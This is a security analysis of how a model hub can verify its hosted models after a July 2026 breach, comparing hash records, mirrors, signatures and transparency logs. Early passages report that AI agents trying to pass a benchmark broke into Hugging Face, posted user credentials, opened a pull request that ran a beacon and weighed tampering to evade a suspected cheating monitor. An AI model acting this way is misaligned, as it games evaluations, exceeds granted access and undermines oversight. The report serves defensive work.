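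An examiner can look at the circumstances of an upload instead of its contents. The platform can compare the network address, software and time of day with the owner's usual habits. This comparison is less reliable than it sounds, because the agents relayed some of their traffic through a Space hosted on Hugging Face itself. Asking the owner is better, and would take a few emails for the 14 user accounts whose credentials an agent posted to the message board. The owner of a neglected repository may never reply, but a sudden upload after two years without any is suspicious in itself. The hardest cases are busy repositories where automated training jobs upload new weights every few hours and no person remembers each upload.

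### Two accounts of one change to the source code

The proposal METR describes also shows how much can depend on how a finding is worded. According to OpenAI, the agents modified the repository and opened a draft pull request (an unfinished proposal to merge changes into the main code). Somebody then closed the pull request and deleted the branch without merging or releasing anything.

noze summarises Hugging Face's finding differently. The agents did have write access, it writes, but the company's review found "no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes". A pull request needs a branch with at least one commit on it. If noze's sentence means that no unauthorised commit ever existed, it contradicts OpenAI's account. It also sits awkwardly with noze's own statement, in the same article, that an agent opened a pull request.

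Dubach removes the contradiction by writing that Hugging Face found no unauthorised commit or workflow change "that shipped through its software supply chain". If he is right, the agents' commit existed but never became part of anything the company released. The reviewers may instead have examined the repository after the branch was gone and reported on what was left. Dubach's reading fits the other facts best, and it makes the finding narrower than noze's sentence suggests.

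The agents' change had an effect even though it wasn't merged. OpenAI says the repository's automatic tests executed a network beacon, a short signal to an outside address that confirms code has run. This means the agents got code to run in Hugging Face's build process. Companies often keep the credentials for publishing software there, so it was useful for Hugging Face to check its published packages separately.

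The claim that "no models were affected" has the same ambiguity. It could mean that every model now on the Hub is genuine, or that no altered model was ever available there. If an agent had replaced a model on 12 July and restored the original a day later, a check on 16 July could have found no altered files. Anyone who downloaded the model in between would still have the altered copy.

### How much a clean result should change the estimate

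Suppose that 1,000 platforms suffer similar breaches and that in 100 of them the intruder alters a model. Each platform runs checks that catch 90% of alterations and raise no false alarms. The checks find 90 of the 100 alterations. The other 910 platforms report a clean result, and 10 of them are wrong. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of tampering from 10% to 1.1% (10 in 910).

In general, let p be the probability of tampering before the checks, and c the detection coverage, which is the probability that the checks would have found an alteration if there was one. A clean result happens in two ways: there was no tampering, with probability 1 − p, or there was tampering and the checks missed it, with probability p(1 − c). Together these come to 1 − pc. The probability of tampering given a clean result is therefore

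p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

| Probability before the checks (p) | After a clean result, c = 0 | c = 50% | c = 90% | c = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.50% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

If the company checked nothing, c is zero and its statement leaves the probability unchanged. "No evidence of tampering" would still be true, so the phrase alone can't justify any particular value of c. The company has to argue for one by describing what it checked.

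The five premises give a way to estimate the coverage, c. Investigators find an alteration only if it was somewhere they looked, it left a record, the record survived, a person or program examined the record, and that person or program recognised the alteration. The coverage is the product of the probabilities of these five steps, each estimated assuming the earlier ones succeeded. If each is 90%, c is only 59%, and a 10% prior probability of alteration falls to 4.4%. To reach a coverage of 90%, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the steps for Hugging Face. But an investigation could quite easily have missed an alteration even if each step probably worked.

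The other number, p, depends mostly on what the intruder wanted. These agents wanted to pass a benchmark. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Neither purpose required changing a model, which is a strong reason for a low p. But the agents were interested in more than reading. One of their main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's infrastructure supplied the programs they had to break into, in which case the agents could have swapped in easier ones. The agents it sent to check found no connection.

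Many agents also believed that an AI model would read their transcripts to catch cheating, though METR's understanding is that OpenAI used no such check. If the agents had also believed that this model was downloaded from the Hub, they would have had a reason to tamper with it. That second belief is much less natural, so a p of 1% or lower seems fair for this breach. Even with checks that had only 50% coverage, the remaining probability of tampering would then be no more than about 0.5%.

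If the intruder broke in to plant a backdoor, p might be 50% or more, and the same checks would leave a one-in-three chance that a model had been altered. The platform could publish the same sentence in both cases.

### Why random sampling misses a targeted change

A platform that can't examine every model might examine a random sample. If an intruder has altered exactly one model on a platform with 2.1 million, roughly the Hub's size in Hugging Face's spring report, a random sample of 10,000 has a 0.48% chance of including it (10,000 divided by 2.1 million). A clean result would lower a 10% prior probability of such tampering to 9.96%. For a 90% chance of finding the altered model, the platform would have to check 1.89 million.

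Random sampling works well when many models have been altered. If a corrupted conversion service had altered 1% of the models, a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly include some of them. If only 145 models had been altered, the same sample would have about an even chance of including at least one. But someone planting a backdoor has little reason to alter even that many when one popular model would be enough.

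It makes more sense to start with the models an intruder would most want to alter. The 200 most downloaded models account for about half of all downloads. If the intruder picks targets in proportion to their downloads, checking those 200 gives coverage of about 50%. That is roughly a hundred times the coverage of the random sample, for a fiftieth of the work. This assumes that each check is perfect.

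It also assumes that the intruder chooses models by popularity. An intruder who expected the platform to check the top 200 could alter the 201st, and one targeting a particular company would alter whatever model that company used. An intruder with stolen tokens might be able to alter only the repositories those tokens gave access to. After the July breach, a sensible order would have been to check the repositories that the 14 exposed accounts could write to, then every repository that changed while the agents were active, and then the most popular models. Adding a small random sample would catch few targeted changes but might reveal an unexpected widespread problem.

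A platform needs to sample only for checks that take people's time or require running the model. With enough computing power, it can use a program to compute the hash of every file it hosts.

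## Comparing hashes with records made before the breach

A platform that hashes every file it hosts gets a list of several million short strings. The list is evidence only if someone compares it with an older list the intruder could not have changed.

### How a hash check works

A hash check compares a file's current hash with one recorded earlier. For large files, Hugging Face uses SHA-256, a hash function that produces a 256-bit result, usually written as 64 characters, regardless of the file's size. Changing one weight by the smallest possible amount changes about half of the hash's bits.

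The calculation uses no secret, so an intruder can hash an altered file as easily as anyone else, but can't choose the resulting hash. There are far more possible files than hashes, so different files with the same SHA-256 hash must exist, but nobody knows how to find them. Trying altered files until one matched a particular hash would take about 2^256 attempts. Finding any two files that share a hash would take about 2^128 attempts, still too many to be practical. A hash function is collision resistant if nobody can feasibly find such a pair.

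An intruder who replaces an existing model has to make a substitute that matches a hash somebody has already recorded. That is harder than making two files with the same hash, which helps only someone who makes both files, such as a publisher who uploads a harmless model and later swaps in a harmful one.

In 2011, programmers discussed different files with the same hash in the comments on LWN's *kernel.org compromised*, a news item about a break-in at the main site for Linux source code. Such files tend to contain long runs of random-looking bytes, which a reviewer would notice in source code. One reader suggested hiding the bytes in firmware, which nobody reads. A weights file looks random throughout, so collision resistance matters more for models than for source code. The programmers were discussing SHA-1, which is no longer collision resistant. In 2017, researchers published two different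 files with the same SHA-1 hash.

### How the Hub identifies a file

The Hub manages each model repository with Git, a version control system. Git computes a revision's identifier from the hashes of the files in it and the identifiers of earlier revisions, as the Linux Foundation's *The cracking of kernel.org* explains. Altering a file in an old revision would therefore change that revision's identifier and those of every later revision. On the Hub, these identifiers are 40 characters long, the length of a SHA-1 hash.

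Weights are too large to keep in Git. According to Hugging Face's *Xet*, a guide to its storage system, the repository holds a small pointer file in place of each large file, and the contents sit in remote storage such as Amazon's S3. The pointer contains the full file's SHA-256 hash and size, and another hash for finding the file in storage, according to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*. The revision identifier, a string of 40 characters, depends on the pointer, so it identifies the exact contents of a whole model, provided that somebody recomputes the hashes.

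Hugging Face acquired Xet when it bought the company XetHub in August 2024. Hugging Face's *Deduplication* describes how Xet cuts a large file into chunks of about 64 kilobytes, discards those it already has and groups the new ones into 64-megabyte blocks. Xet stores each block once, under the block's own hash, even if several repositories use it. The draft specification, IETF's *XET* (2025), identifies chunks, blocks and complete files by cryptographic hashes, so software can check the data at any of these levels.

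An investigator can save work by hashing each shared block only once. But a corrupted block could affect every model that uses it. Intact blocks also don't guarantee an intact file, because the system has to join the right chunks in the right order. The SHA-256 hash of the reassembled file would reveal an error in the chunks or their order.

Downloaders can use the same identifiers. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* describes a `--revision` option that requests a particular revision instead of the latest one, which is called pinning. The option accepts a revision identifier, a branch name or a tag, but only the identifier always refers to the same content. Each upload to a branch changes what the branch name refers to, and someone with write access can delete a tag and create another with the same name. The software stores each download in a local folder named after its revision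 identifier, so many users have a record of which revision they received.

The same guide describes `hf cache verify`, a command that checks local files against their hashes on the Hub. Users can specify a revision and can also check an ordinary folder. If a hash differs, the command lists the mismatch and reports failure. Missing or extra files produce only a warning unless the user asks for an error. Anyone checking for tampering should ask for one, since an added program file can be as harmful as a changed one.

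### A match shows only that two things agree

The command is mainly for finding damaged local copies, and it can mislead someone who uses it to test the Hub. Suppose an intruder overwrites a model's weights in storage but leaves the pointer file alone, and a user then verifies a copy downloaded in June. The command presumably takes its checksum from the pointer, so the June copy would match because both are genuine. Anyone who then downloads the model would still get the altered weights. To test what the Hub now delivers, the user has to download the model again and compare the new files with the June copy.

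If the intruder changes the pointer too, the new download will match its checksum on the Hub, so a check that uses only the platform's current files and hashes can't detect the alteration. The revision identifier will have changed, but the user has to know the old one to notice.

A useful reference must therefore be older than the breach and out of the intruder's reach. A record of the hashes is enough, without a copy of the weights. In a later discussion on LWN, a reader wished that a Linux maintainer had included the revision identifier in the announcement of a new release. Attackers who controlled kernel.org could have changed the identifier there, but not the copies on LWN or in a mailing-list archive.

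Such a record for the Hub would be small enough for a university to save every night on an ordinary laptop. The current revision identifiers of 2.96 million models, at 40 characters each, take up about 120 megabytes, and the repository names would perhaps double that. After a breach, anyone could use the list to see which models had moved to a different revision, though somebody would still have to hash the stored files to confirm that they matched their pointers.

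RubyGems.org, which distributes packages of Ruby code called gems, has twice found its records too recent to rule out tampering. *RubyGems.org gem replacement vulnerability and mitigation* (Radcliffe, 2016) reported a flaw that could have let attackers replace certain packages. One part of the flaw dated from June 2014 and another from the site's beginnings, but the site had recorded SHA-256 hashes at upload only since 8 February 2015. The team could confirm that packages uploaded after that date hadn't changed. For older packages, it could show only that they hadn't changed since the records began, so it asked the developers of those at risk to inspect them.

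The team also used a second kind of record, the old versions its storage kept whenever someone overwrote a file. More than 750 packages had several versions. The team compared the dates of these versions with the upload dates in its database and found six that differed by more than five seconds. In two of the six, the contents also differed, but the team read through the differences and found them harmless. This method reduced hundreds of suspicious cases to two that needed human review, though reading through the differences would not work for a model's weights.

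In October 2017 the site fixed a worse flaw, which could have let an attacker run code on its servers and may have been there since 2012. The hashes again matched, and older packages had no new versions in storage. Patterson (2017), in *Unsafe Object Deserialization Vulnerability in RubyGems*, still did not rule out tampering entirely, because the flaw might have been almost three years older than the hash records. The hashes were also in the site's own database, which an attacker who could run code on the servers might have been able to edit. The versioned storage made tampering harder to hide, since the attacker would also have had to remove the old versions.

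### RubyGems.org compares its packages with outside mirrors

RubyGems.org carried out a more convincing check in 2013, after an attacker exploited a flaw on 30 January to run code on the site. Other organisations ran mirrors, which are copies of the whole collection on separate servers. *Data Verification* (Evan, 2013) describes how volunteers used these mirrors for the check over the next day and a half.

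One volunteer, Mark Imbriaco, downloaded every package from the site's storage. He searched the packages' descriptions for other attempts to exploit the flaw, found none, and published a hash of each file. People who ran mirrors then hashed their own copies and compared the results. They confirmed 95% of the packages against more than one source.

One of the mirrors, owned by AT&T, held copies of the packages made in late November 2012, about two months before the attack, according to drbrain's *AT&T RubyGems mirror checksums*. It held 84% of the packages and lacked prereleases, the trial versions that authors publish before a finished one. The volunteers computed its hashes only on 30 January, but this didn't weaken the evidence, because the files dated from November and were on AT&T's servers. A mirror updated after the attack would have been no use, since it would have copied any altered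 packages.

The remaining 5% took more work to sort. Some packages were missing from the mirrors because their authors had withdrawn them. The team accepted others from the previous 20 days based on the storage logs. This is weaker evidence, because a log can show when a file arrived, but the team had no second copy to compare it with. The team withdrew the last 80, all prereleases, and began asking their authors to upload new versions.

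Evan concluded that all packages on the site were free of tampering. The claim was well supported for the large majority, and Evan could say "all" partly because the team had stopped distributing the packages it couldn't check. The team also published its hashes and tools, so an outsider with an old mirror could repeat the comparison. Hugging Face's July 2026 statements about its models don't give outsiders a comparable check they could repeat.

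### Developers' copies protect the Linux source code

On 28 August 2011 the administrators of kernel.org discovered that an intruder had gained full control of its main server. The site distributes the source code of Linux, so a hidden change could have spread to millions of machines. In their first notice, the administrators said they believed the source code was unaffected and were still verifying this. The Linux Foundation's article was much more confident, saying "we really know it".

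The confidence rested on Git's linked history. Each release had an identifier that depended on every earlier state of the code and on nearly 40,000 files (a figure from the site's statement in iTnews' *Linux kernel repository compromised*). Thousands of developers had their own full copies. If the intruder had altered an old file, the identifiers would no longer have matched those in the copies, and Git would have raised an error the next time a developer updated. The Linux Foundation pointed out that this check happened automatically many times a day.

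These copies also kept the evidence reliable despite a mistake about when the breach began. The first notice dated the break-in to August 2011. Léveillé (2024), in *Ebury is alive but unseen*, used records seized from a criminal group to show that its password-stealing program had been on at least four of the Linux Foundation's servers between 2009 and 2011. Two had probably been infected for as long as two years, and the group had readable passwords for 275 users. A backup from July 2011 would therefore have been too recent to serve as a reference, but a developer's copy from 2008 would still have been good for all the history up to that point.

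Git protects old revisions better than new ones. The blog git-blame (2011) considered what would happen if an intruder added a malicious revision on top of the genuine history. In a repository that several people write to, a developer might assume a colleague had added it and merge it into their own work. The Linux maintainers were safer because each had a personal repository on the site and prepared the changes elsewhere. If Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, found a revision in his repository that he hadn't made, he would know something was wrong.

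Many model repositories resemble the more dangerous case, because an organisation's staff and automated training jobs may all upload to the same repository. Most people who download a model fetch only the current files and not the history, so their computers don't automatically warn them as the kernel developers' computers did, and somebody has to ask them to compare hashes.

Kernel.org also offered each release as a compressed archive outside Git, and readers on LWN worried more about these archives. The site's server signed them automatically, so an intruder who controlled the server might have been able to get a malicious one signed. One reader checked the archives of two releases by generating his own from the Git history, and his were byte-for-byte identical to the published ones.

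*Kernel.org's road to recovery* (Corbet, 2011) reports that the site restored only a few of the most important repositories when it reopened in October. Other developers first had to prove their identities. In *kernel.org status* (2011), the administrator H. Peter Anvin told them to begin by making sure that their own systems were clean. An intruder who had spent time on the site could have captured developers' passwords there or reached their computers, and a developer with an infected machine can't reliably tell which files are genuine.

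### Verifying a whole hub

To combine these methods after a breach like the one in July 2026, a platform would first have to decide which period to examine. The agents' recovered actions begin at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, according to the timeline that Schneier quotes, and end on 13 July. That window is too narrow for hosted models, because agents had already used exposed tokens on the Hub on 26 May and OpenAI was still finding Hugging Face credentials on 20 July. A cautious window would begin before 26 May and end when the platform had revoked the last credential it knew about. Reference copies would have to date from before the window.

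The platform would then list every revision created in the window, and every branch or tag that moved to a different revision. The second list matters because an intruder could point the main branch at an older revision with a known flaw without creating a new one. To make these lists independent of its current records, the platform would compare an old list of names and identifiers with the present one. It should also list repositories that changed owner or disappeared.

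The next step is to read each stored file in full, compute its SHA-256 hash and compare the result with the pointer. The platform has to include repositories without new revisions, because replacing a file directly in storage doesn't create a revision.

The amount of data depends on the average size of a model repository. Examples in Hugging Face's command-line guide list the older language model GPT-2 at about 5.6 gigabytes and Microsoft's UserLM-8b at 32.1 gigabytes. Neither is an average, and the Hub has many much smaller models and a few files of a terabyte or more, but these sizes give a plausible range. Multiplying them by 2.96 million repositories gives 17 to 95 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Old revisions would add to this, and shared blocks would reduce it.

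*Xet-backed storage benchmarks* reports uploads of 50-gigabyte files at about 400 megabytes per second from a large rented machine with 96 virtual processors. Reading and hashing alone should be faster, because uploading also involves splitting the file and sending it. The table uses the upload speed as the slow case and the maximum speed of the machine's network connection, 12.5 gigabytes per second, as the fast case.

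| Assumed average size | Total data | 100 machines, slow case | 100 machines, fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 GB | 17 petabytes | 4.8 days | 3.7 hours |
| 32.1 GB | 95 petabytes | 27 days | 21 hours |

The fast case optimistically assumes that the storage system can supply the data that quickly while also serving ordinary downloads. Hugging Face would have needed 5 to 30 such machines in the fast case, or 160 to 920 in the slow one, to rehash everything in the three days before its first claim about models. A complete check before 16 July was therefore possible but would have been hard to organise during an emergency. Checking only the 200 most downloaded models would be much less work. Even if each took up a terabyte, one machine could hash them all in six days in the slow case.

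A successful rehash shows only that the files match their pointers, so the platform still needs references from outside its own systems. The best are the publishers' original files, if the publishers kept them. Popular models will also have mirrors and thousands of users with older downloads. The platform could publish the current hashes and invite these users to compare, as RubyGems.org did. Several independent matches are stronger evidence than one, since a single user may be wrong about when they downloaded a file.

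Backups can cover models that hardly anyone has downloaded, but the platform's own backups count as references only if the intruder could not have changed them. The July agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, so the company would have to show that those credentials could not have been used to overwrite or delete the backups.

For each new revision in the window, the platform would ask the owner to confirm the upload. The owner should hash the file on the machine that produced it and compare that hash with the one on the Hub. Asking only "Did you upload something on 12 July?" isn't enough, because the intruder might have replaced a genuine upload made the same day. If the owner's token was among those stolen, the platform should first ask the owner to check that machine for signs of intrusion, as Anvin asked the kernel developers to do.

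Some models will have no usable reference, and some owners won't answer. RubyGems.org could withdraw 80 packages without much disruption, but a hub might have hundreds of thousands of unverified models, and withdrawing them all would break many people's software. The hub could instead mark these models as unverified on their pages and in the download software, and publish a list of them.

### Alterations that matching hashes miss

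A file uploaded with a stolen token gets correct hashes, like any other upload. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project on open-source security, describes this problem at RubyGems.org, where an attacker who logs in with a developer's reused password can publish a malicious version and "the checksums match". Comparing the file with a hash recorded before the breach will reveal the change, but it will also flag every genuine update, so the platform still needs the owner to confirm which changes are genuine.

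Rehashing the storage can't detect selective serving, in which an intruder sends altered files only to chosen downloaders. In 2011, an LWN reader pointed out that the reassurances about Linux assumed kernel.org sent everyone the same contents. A targeted downloader can't rely on `hf cache verify`, because an intruder who controls the responses to download requests could also send a false checksum. Pinning a revision isn't enough either, because the server can return altered files for the pinned revision. The downloader has to hash the files they received and compare the results with hashes from another source.

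Copies downloaded during the breach can help detect tampering, although they can't serve as references. If a company downloaded a model on 12 July and its copy differs from the genuine revision, the Hub may have sent it an altered file. The same comparison could show that an intruder replaced a model for a day and then restored it. The platform would need to ask for these copies before users' software deleted or updated them.

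A model that first appeared on the Hub during the breach has no earlier copy there. If the publisher trained it on a rented machine and kept no copy or hash after the upload, there is nothing to compare the hosted file with.

A model that was malicious when its publisher released it will have the same hash as every unaltered copy, so comparing its hash with earlier records of that release won't reveal the problem. The fake OpenAI privacy filter of May 2026 would have passed this check until it was removed, unless someone had compared it with OpenAI's genuine release.

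## Digital signatures and public logs

A hash recorded before a breach helps only people who can get it from somewhere the intruder couldn't edit. A publisher's digital signature, by contrast, can be stored beside the model on the compromised platform, because an intruder who changes the files can't make a matching signature without the publisher's secret key.

### What a signature adds to a hash

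To sign anything, a publisher first generates two linked numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets, describes the usual procedure, in which software hashes the content and signs the short result. For content m and hash function H:

h = H(m)
s = Sign(private key, h)
Verify(public key, h, s) = true or false

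Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a hash that hasn't already been signed. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key approved exactly these bytes.

A digital signature doesn't show who made it. The downloader needs a separate reason to believe that the public key belongs to, say, IBM. This is usually a certificate, a statement signed by an authority the downloader already trusts that the key belongs to a particular company or email address.

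### Signing and verifying a whole model

A model consists of many files, and signing each one separately would let an intruder mix files from different releases. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification, OMS for short, treats the folder as a unit. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed it with Google, NVIDIA, HiddenLayer and others. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. To sign a model, the publisher's software takes four steps:

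1. It hashes every file in the folder, including the tokenizer and configuration.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It puts the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them into one small file, the bundle, which the publisher uploads with the model.

The downloader's software then hashes the files it received and compares the results with the manifest. It checks the manifest's signature and the certificate behind it. Finally, it compares the signer's identity with the one the downloader expected.

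Without the last comparison, the other checks would offer almost no protection, because anybody can sign a model under their own email address. An intruder could replace the weights, sign the result and pass every other check. IBM, which signs its Granite language models this way, tells users to specify a particular IBM email address when they verify. It gives the address on its own website, which an intruder at Hugging Face could not edit. A user who copied the address from the model's page on the Hub would not be protected, because the intruder could edit that page too.

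A signature also covers only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tests an attack through templates and finds that signing only the weights doesn't stop it. Signing and checking the whole release would stop it, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this because they treat templates and configuration as code they can keep editing. An intruder could also add files that the manifest doesn't list. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, which applies OMS to folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents, recommends strict checking, which fails if the folder contains any unlisted file. The tool also has an option to ignore unlisted files, which would let a program added by an intruder pass the check.

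Checking a downloaded model need not add much time. Kliukovkin (2026, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*) timed downloads of 140 gigabytes, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the download time. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, because the machine had to read everything from disk again. He did not time the signature check itself, but the time it takes doesn't depend on the size of the model.

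### Signing with an identity instead of a stored key

Publishers often manage their signing keys badly. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) checked signatures on Maven Central, the main source of Java packages, and found that only 72.9% of those from 2023 were valid. Over 99% of the failures were caused by problems with public keys, most often expired keys.

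Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need for a long-lived signing key. The signer logs in to an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, which issues a token confirming their email address or account. The signer's software generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that ties the public key to that identity. The software then signs the manifest, records the signature in a public log and deletes the private key.

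Anyone who verifies the model two years later will find that the certificate has expired. But the log entry is timestamped, so their software can confirm that the model was signed during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* calls this keyless signing, the common name, although a key does exist briefly. Publishers no longer have to guard a key for years, but they must still guard their account, and everyone has to trust the identity provider and Sigstore's certificate authority.

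### How a public log exposes different versions

Sigstore's log is a transparency log, a public record whose operator can add entries but can't change or remove them unnoticed. The log's software hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until a single hash, called the root, remains. Changing or deleting any old entry changes the root.

The operator can prove that an entry is in a log of n entries by supplying about log₂ n hashes. For a billion entries that means 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, so a downloader never needs the whole log. A similarly short proof shows that today's log is yesterday's with new entries at the end.

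Such a log makes it much harder to send an altered model to one company and the genuine one to everybody else. Suppose the company's software accepts a model only with the publisher's signature and proof that the signature is in the log. An intruder who has taken over the publisher's account can sign an altered model, but the software will reject the model unless the intruder also enters the signature in the log. The publisher can then search the log for its own name and find an entry it didn't make.

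An intruder who also controlled the log could show the company a false copy containing the extra entry. The root of that copy would then differ from the root other people have for a log of the same length. Since the operator signs each root, two conflicting roots prove that it presented two logs, but somebody has to compare them. A log's operator can recruit outside organisations as witnesses, which countersign a root only after checking that it extends the last one they saw, and the downloader's software can require their signatures.

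All this depends on publishers reading the log. If IBM never looked for unexpected entries under its name, a false one could remain in the public log unnoticed.

A log can also help with files that nobody has signed. Since 2019, the download tool for the Go programming language has by default checked the hash of each public package version against a public log, so that everyone who requests a version gets the same contents. A model hub could log every new revision the same way without asking publishers to do anything. The log would reveal if the hub sent different files for the same revision. It would not show that an upload made with a stolen token was unauthorized, but it would give the owner a list of uploads from which the intruder couldn't delete entries.

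### Publisher, platform and build service

Many package registries sign the files they distribute, and users may mistake the registry's signature for the author's. According to *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026), the registry's signature shows that a file matches what somebody uploaded, which protects users against a tampered mirror. But the registry also signs files uploaded with a stolen token. Schorlemmer and colleagues point out that users also can't detect a change made inside the registry before it signs the file.

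A platform's signature means more when the platform made the file. Debian, a Linux distribution, builds its packages on its own machines from source code that approved packagers upload, then signs the result. A model hub can vouch for less because it mostly distributes models that other people trained.

The same distinction applies to companies that redistribute models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* uses a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's NGC catalogue as an example of signing. The signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but it isn't evidence from Meta that the copy is faithful. Most users will reasonably trust NVIDIA on that. They have less reason to trust an unknown hobbyist who offers a quantized version, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, observe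 that a dishonest converter can put a valid signature on a backdoored copy. The original publisher's signature doesn't cover the new file, so users would have to repeat the conversion to confirm that the copy is faithful.

The long-standing way to sign work on the Hub is through Git, which lets users sign individual commits. A repository can mix signed and unsigned commits, and Schorlemmer and colleagues warn that each signature then covers only its own change. Hugging Face marks valid signatures on its website but doesn't publish the keys needed to check them elsewhere. A user who asked about this in the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys* was told that the feature didn't exist and had no planned date. The company's engineers also declined when Schorlemmer and colleagues asked for access to the keys. Unless a publisher shares its key some other way, outsiders have to rely on Hugging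 Face's website to check a signature, and an intruder might control that website.

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of how a file was made. For software, it typically names the source repository, the commit and the automated process that built the package. For a model, it could name the training data, the code and the model the publisher started from. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, recommends that producers publish such signed claims and that users first decide whether they trust the claimant. That order is right because a signature ties a claim to a person but doesn't make it true. After a breach, an attestation is useful mainly against a thief with an upload token, who can upload a file but can't get the publisher's build service to sign a statement that it built the file.

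The table is based on the worst case, in which an intruder can change every file and page on the platform and use every key stored there.

| Evidence | Does it survive? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | Yes | The user gets the expected identity from outside the platform and rejects unsigned files |
| Platform's signature | No | The intruder can sign altered files with the platform's key |
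| Signed commit on the Hub | Only in part | The publisher has to supply its public key directly, since the intruder controls the "verified" mark |
| Provenance attestation | Yes, if the build service is separate | The user checks which build process the publisher normally uses |
| Transparency log | Yes, if outsiders run or witness it | Publishers watch for false entries |

NVIDIA's instructions do not meet the condition for a publisher's signature. *Model Signature Verification* has users download the model, the signature and the certificate from the same NGC platform, so an intruder who controlled all of NGC could replace all three. Only users who had saved the certificate earlier or obtained it from another source would see the verification fail.

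### How many models carry signatures

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC since March 2025 and says it was the first major model hub to do so. HiddenLayer, which helped write the specification, lists Google's Kaggle among the hubs adopting it.

The Hub is far behind, although the available counts are old. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. Schorlemmer and colleagues examined the 2.02 million commits made in 2023 to about 100,000 repositories. Only 1,240 had signatures, and Hugging Face's website showed 296 of those as valid, or about one commit in 6,800. Both counts cover Git signatures and predate OMS, so they would not include a bundle such as IBM's. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2025 or 2026.

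Data from GitHub suggest that machine learning developers rarely sign their code either. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on a third of 869,437 commits, but GitHub automatically signs commits made through its website. Without those and commits by bots, the share fell to 9.65%. In the machine learning repositories, 82 of 1,723 contributors had correctly signed anything.

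Even where signatures exist, users usually have to check them by hand. NVIDIA's software for running models compares checksums automatically, but users have to install a separate tool to check signatures. Red Hat distributes an add-on that checks signatures before a model starts, but only for workloads an administrator has marked. Kliukovkin, who writes that enforcement at download "remains manual", has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used system for running models. As of July 2026, the project was still reviewing the proposal.

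Hugging Face does not appear to have announced model signing since the July breach. On 3 September, NVIDIA agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promises help with the platform's reliability and safety but doesn't mention signatures. According to the announcement, the Hub has more than 500 NVIDIA models, so NVIDIA could start by signing its own files there, without waiting for the purchase or for other publishers.

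In August, NVIDIA (2026) listed two signed versions of a Nemotron language model in NGC, under the names "hf-b3caaab" and "hf-3db7814". The seven characters after "hf-" look like shortened revision identifiers from the Hugging Face Hub. If they are, a user could download the model from the Hub and check it against NVIDIA's signature from NGC, as long as the Hub and NGC folders hold the same files.

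The breach alone probably won't persuade publishers to sign. Schorlemmer and colleagues studied whether signing changed after well-known attacks. A break-in at Docker Hub in April 2019 forced over 100,000 users to secure their accounts but had little visible effect on signing there. The rate rose around the start of 2020, after the site made information about the origin of images more prominent. Maven Central, which requires signatures, had them on 97.1% of its files in 2023, while the other three registries were each below 2%. Java developers may differ from people who publish models, but the gap is so large that a requirement from the Hub would very likely increase signing more than another breach would.

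### Stolen keys and forged tokens

A thief who copies a publisher's private key can sign anything, and the result will pass verification. The publisher can revoke the key, but without independent evidence of when each signature was made, users have to either reject the genuine old signatures along with the forged ones or accept both. A public log records when each signature was added, so software can still accept the entries from before the theft.

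With keyless signing, a thief needs access to the publisher's account rather than a signing key. The thief can then sign files, but downloaders will accept only signatures logged under the publisher's name. After a breach, the publisher can check the log and disown the false entries. The log is better evidence than a repository's revision history, which an intruder on the platform might have edited.

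The tokens forged in July 2026 would, at worst, have let the agents upload files as any user. They would not have let the agents sign a model as IBM, because Sigstore's certificate authority doesn't accept Hugging Face's internal tokens as proof of an IBM email address. Anyone who checked the model's signature against IBM's address would have rejected the upload. But if Hugging Face had automatically signed every upload itself, a forged upload would have received a valid platform signature.

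Publishers would find it easiest to sign with their existing hub accounts, but the hub would then have to confirm their identities to the certificate authority. Anyone who stole the hub's key for those confirmations could sign as any publisher on the hub. Publishers would be safer using an identity from another company, even if that means an extra login.

### Malicious code inserted before signing

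In December 2020, investigators revealed that attackers had broken into SolarWinds, whose network management software many governments and large companies used. The attackers inserted a backdoor while the company's build system was compiling updates, which SolarWinds then signed and sent to customers. According to HiddenLayer, the backdoored libraries carried a valid certificate. Customers who checked it were right to conclude that SolarWinds had released the software.

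A transparency log would not have flagged the altered SolarWinds release, since the company really had signed it. An ordinary provenance attestation would probably have looked normal too, because the build used the expected source code on the expected machines. Someone might have caught the change by rebuilding the software elsewhere and comparing the results.

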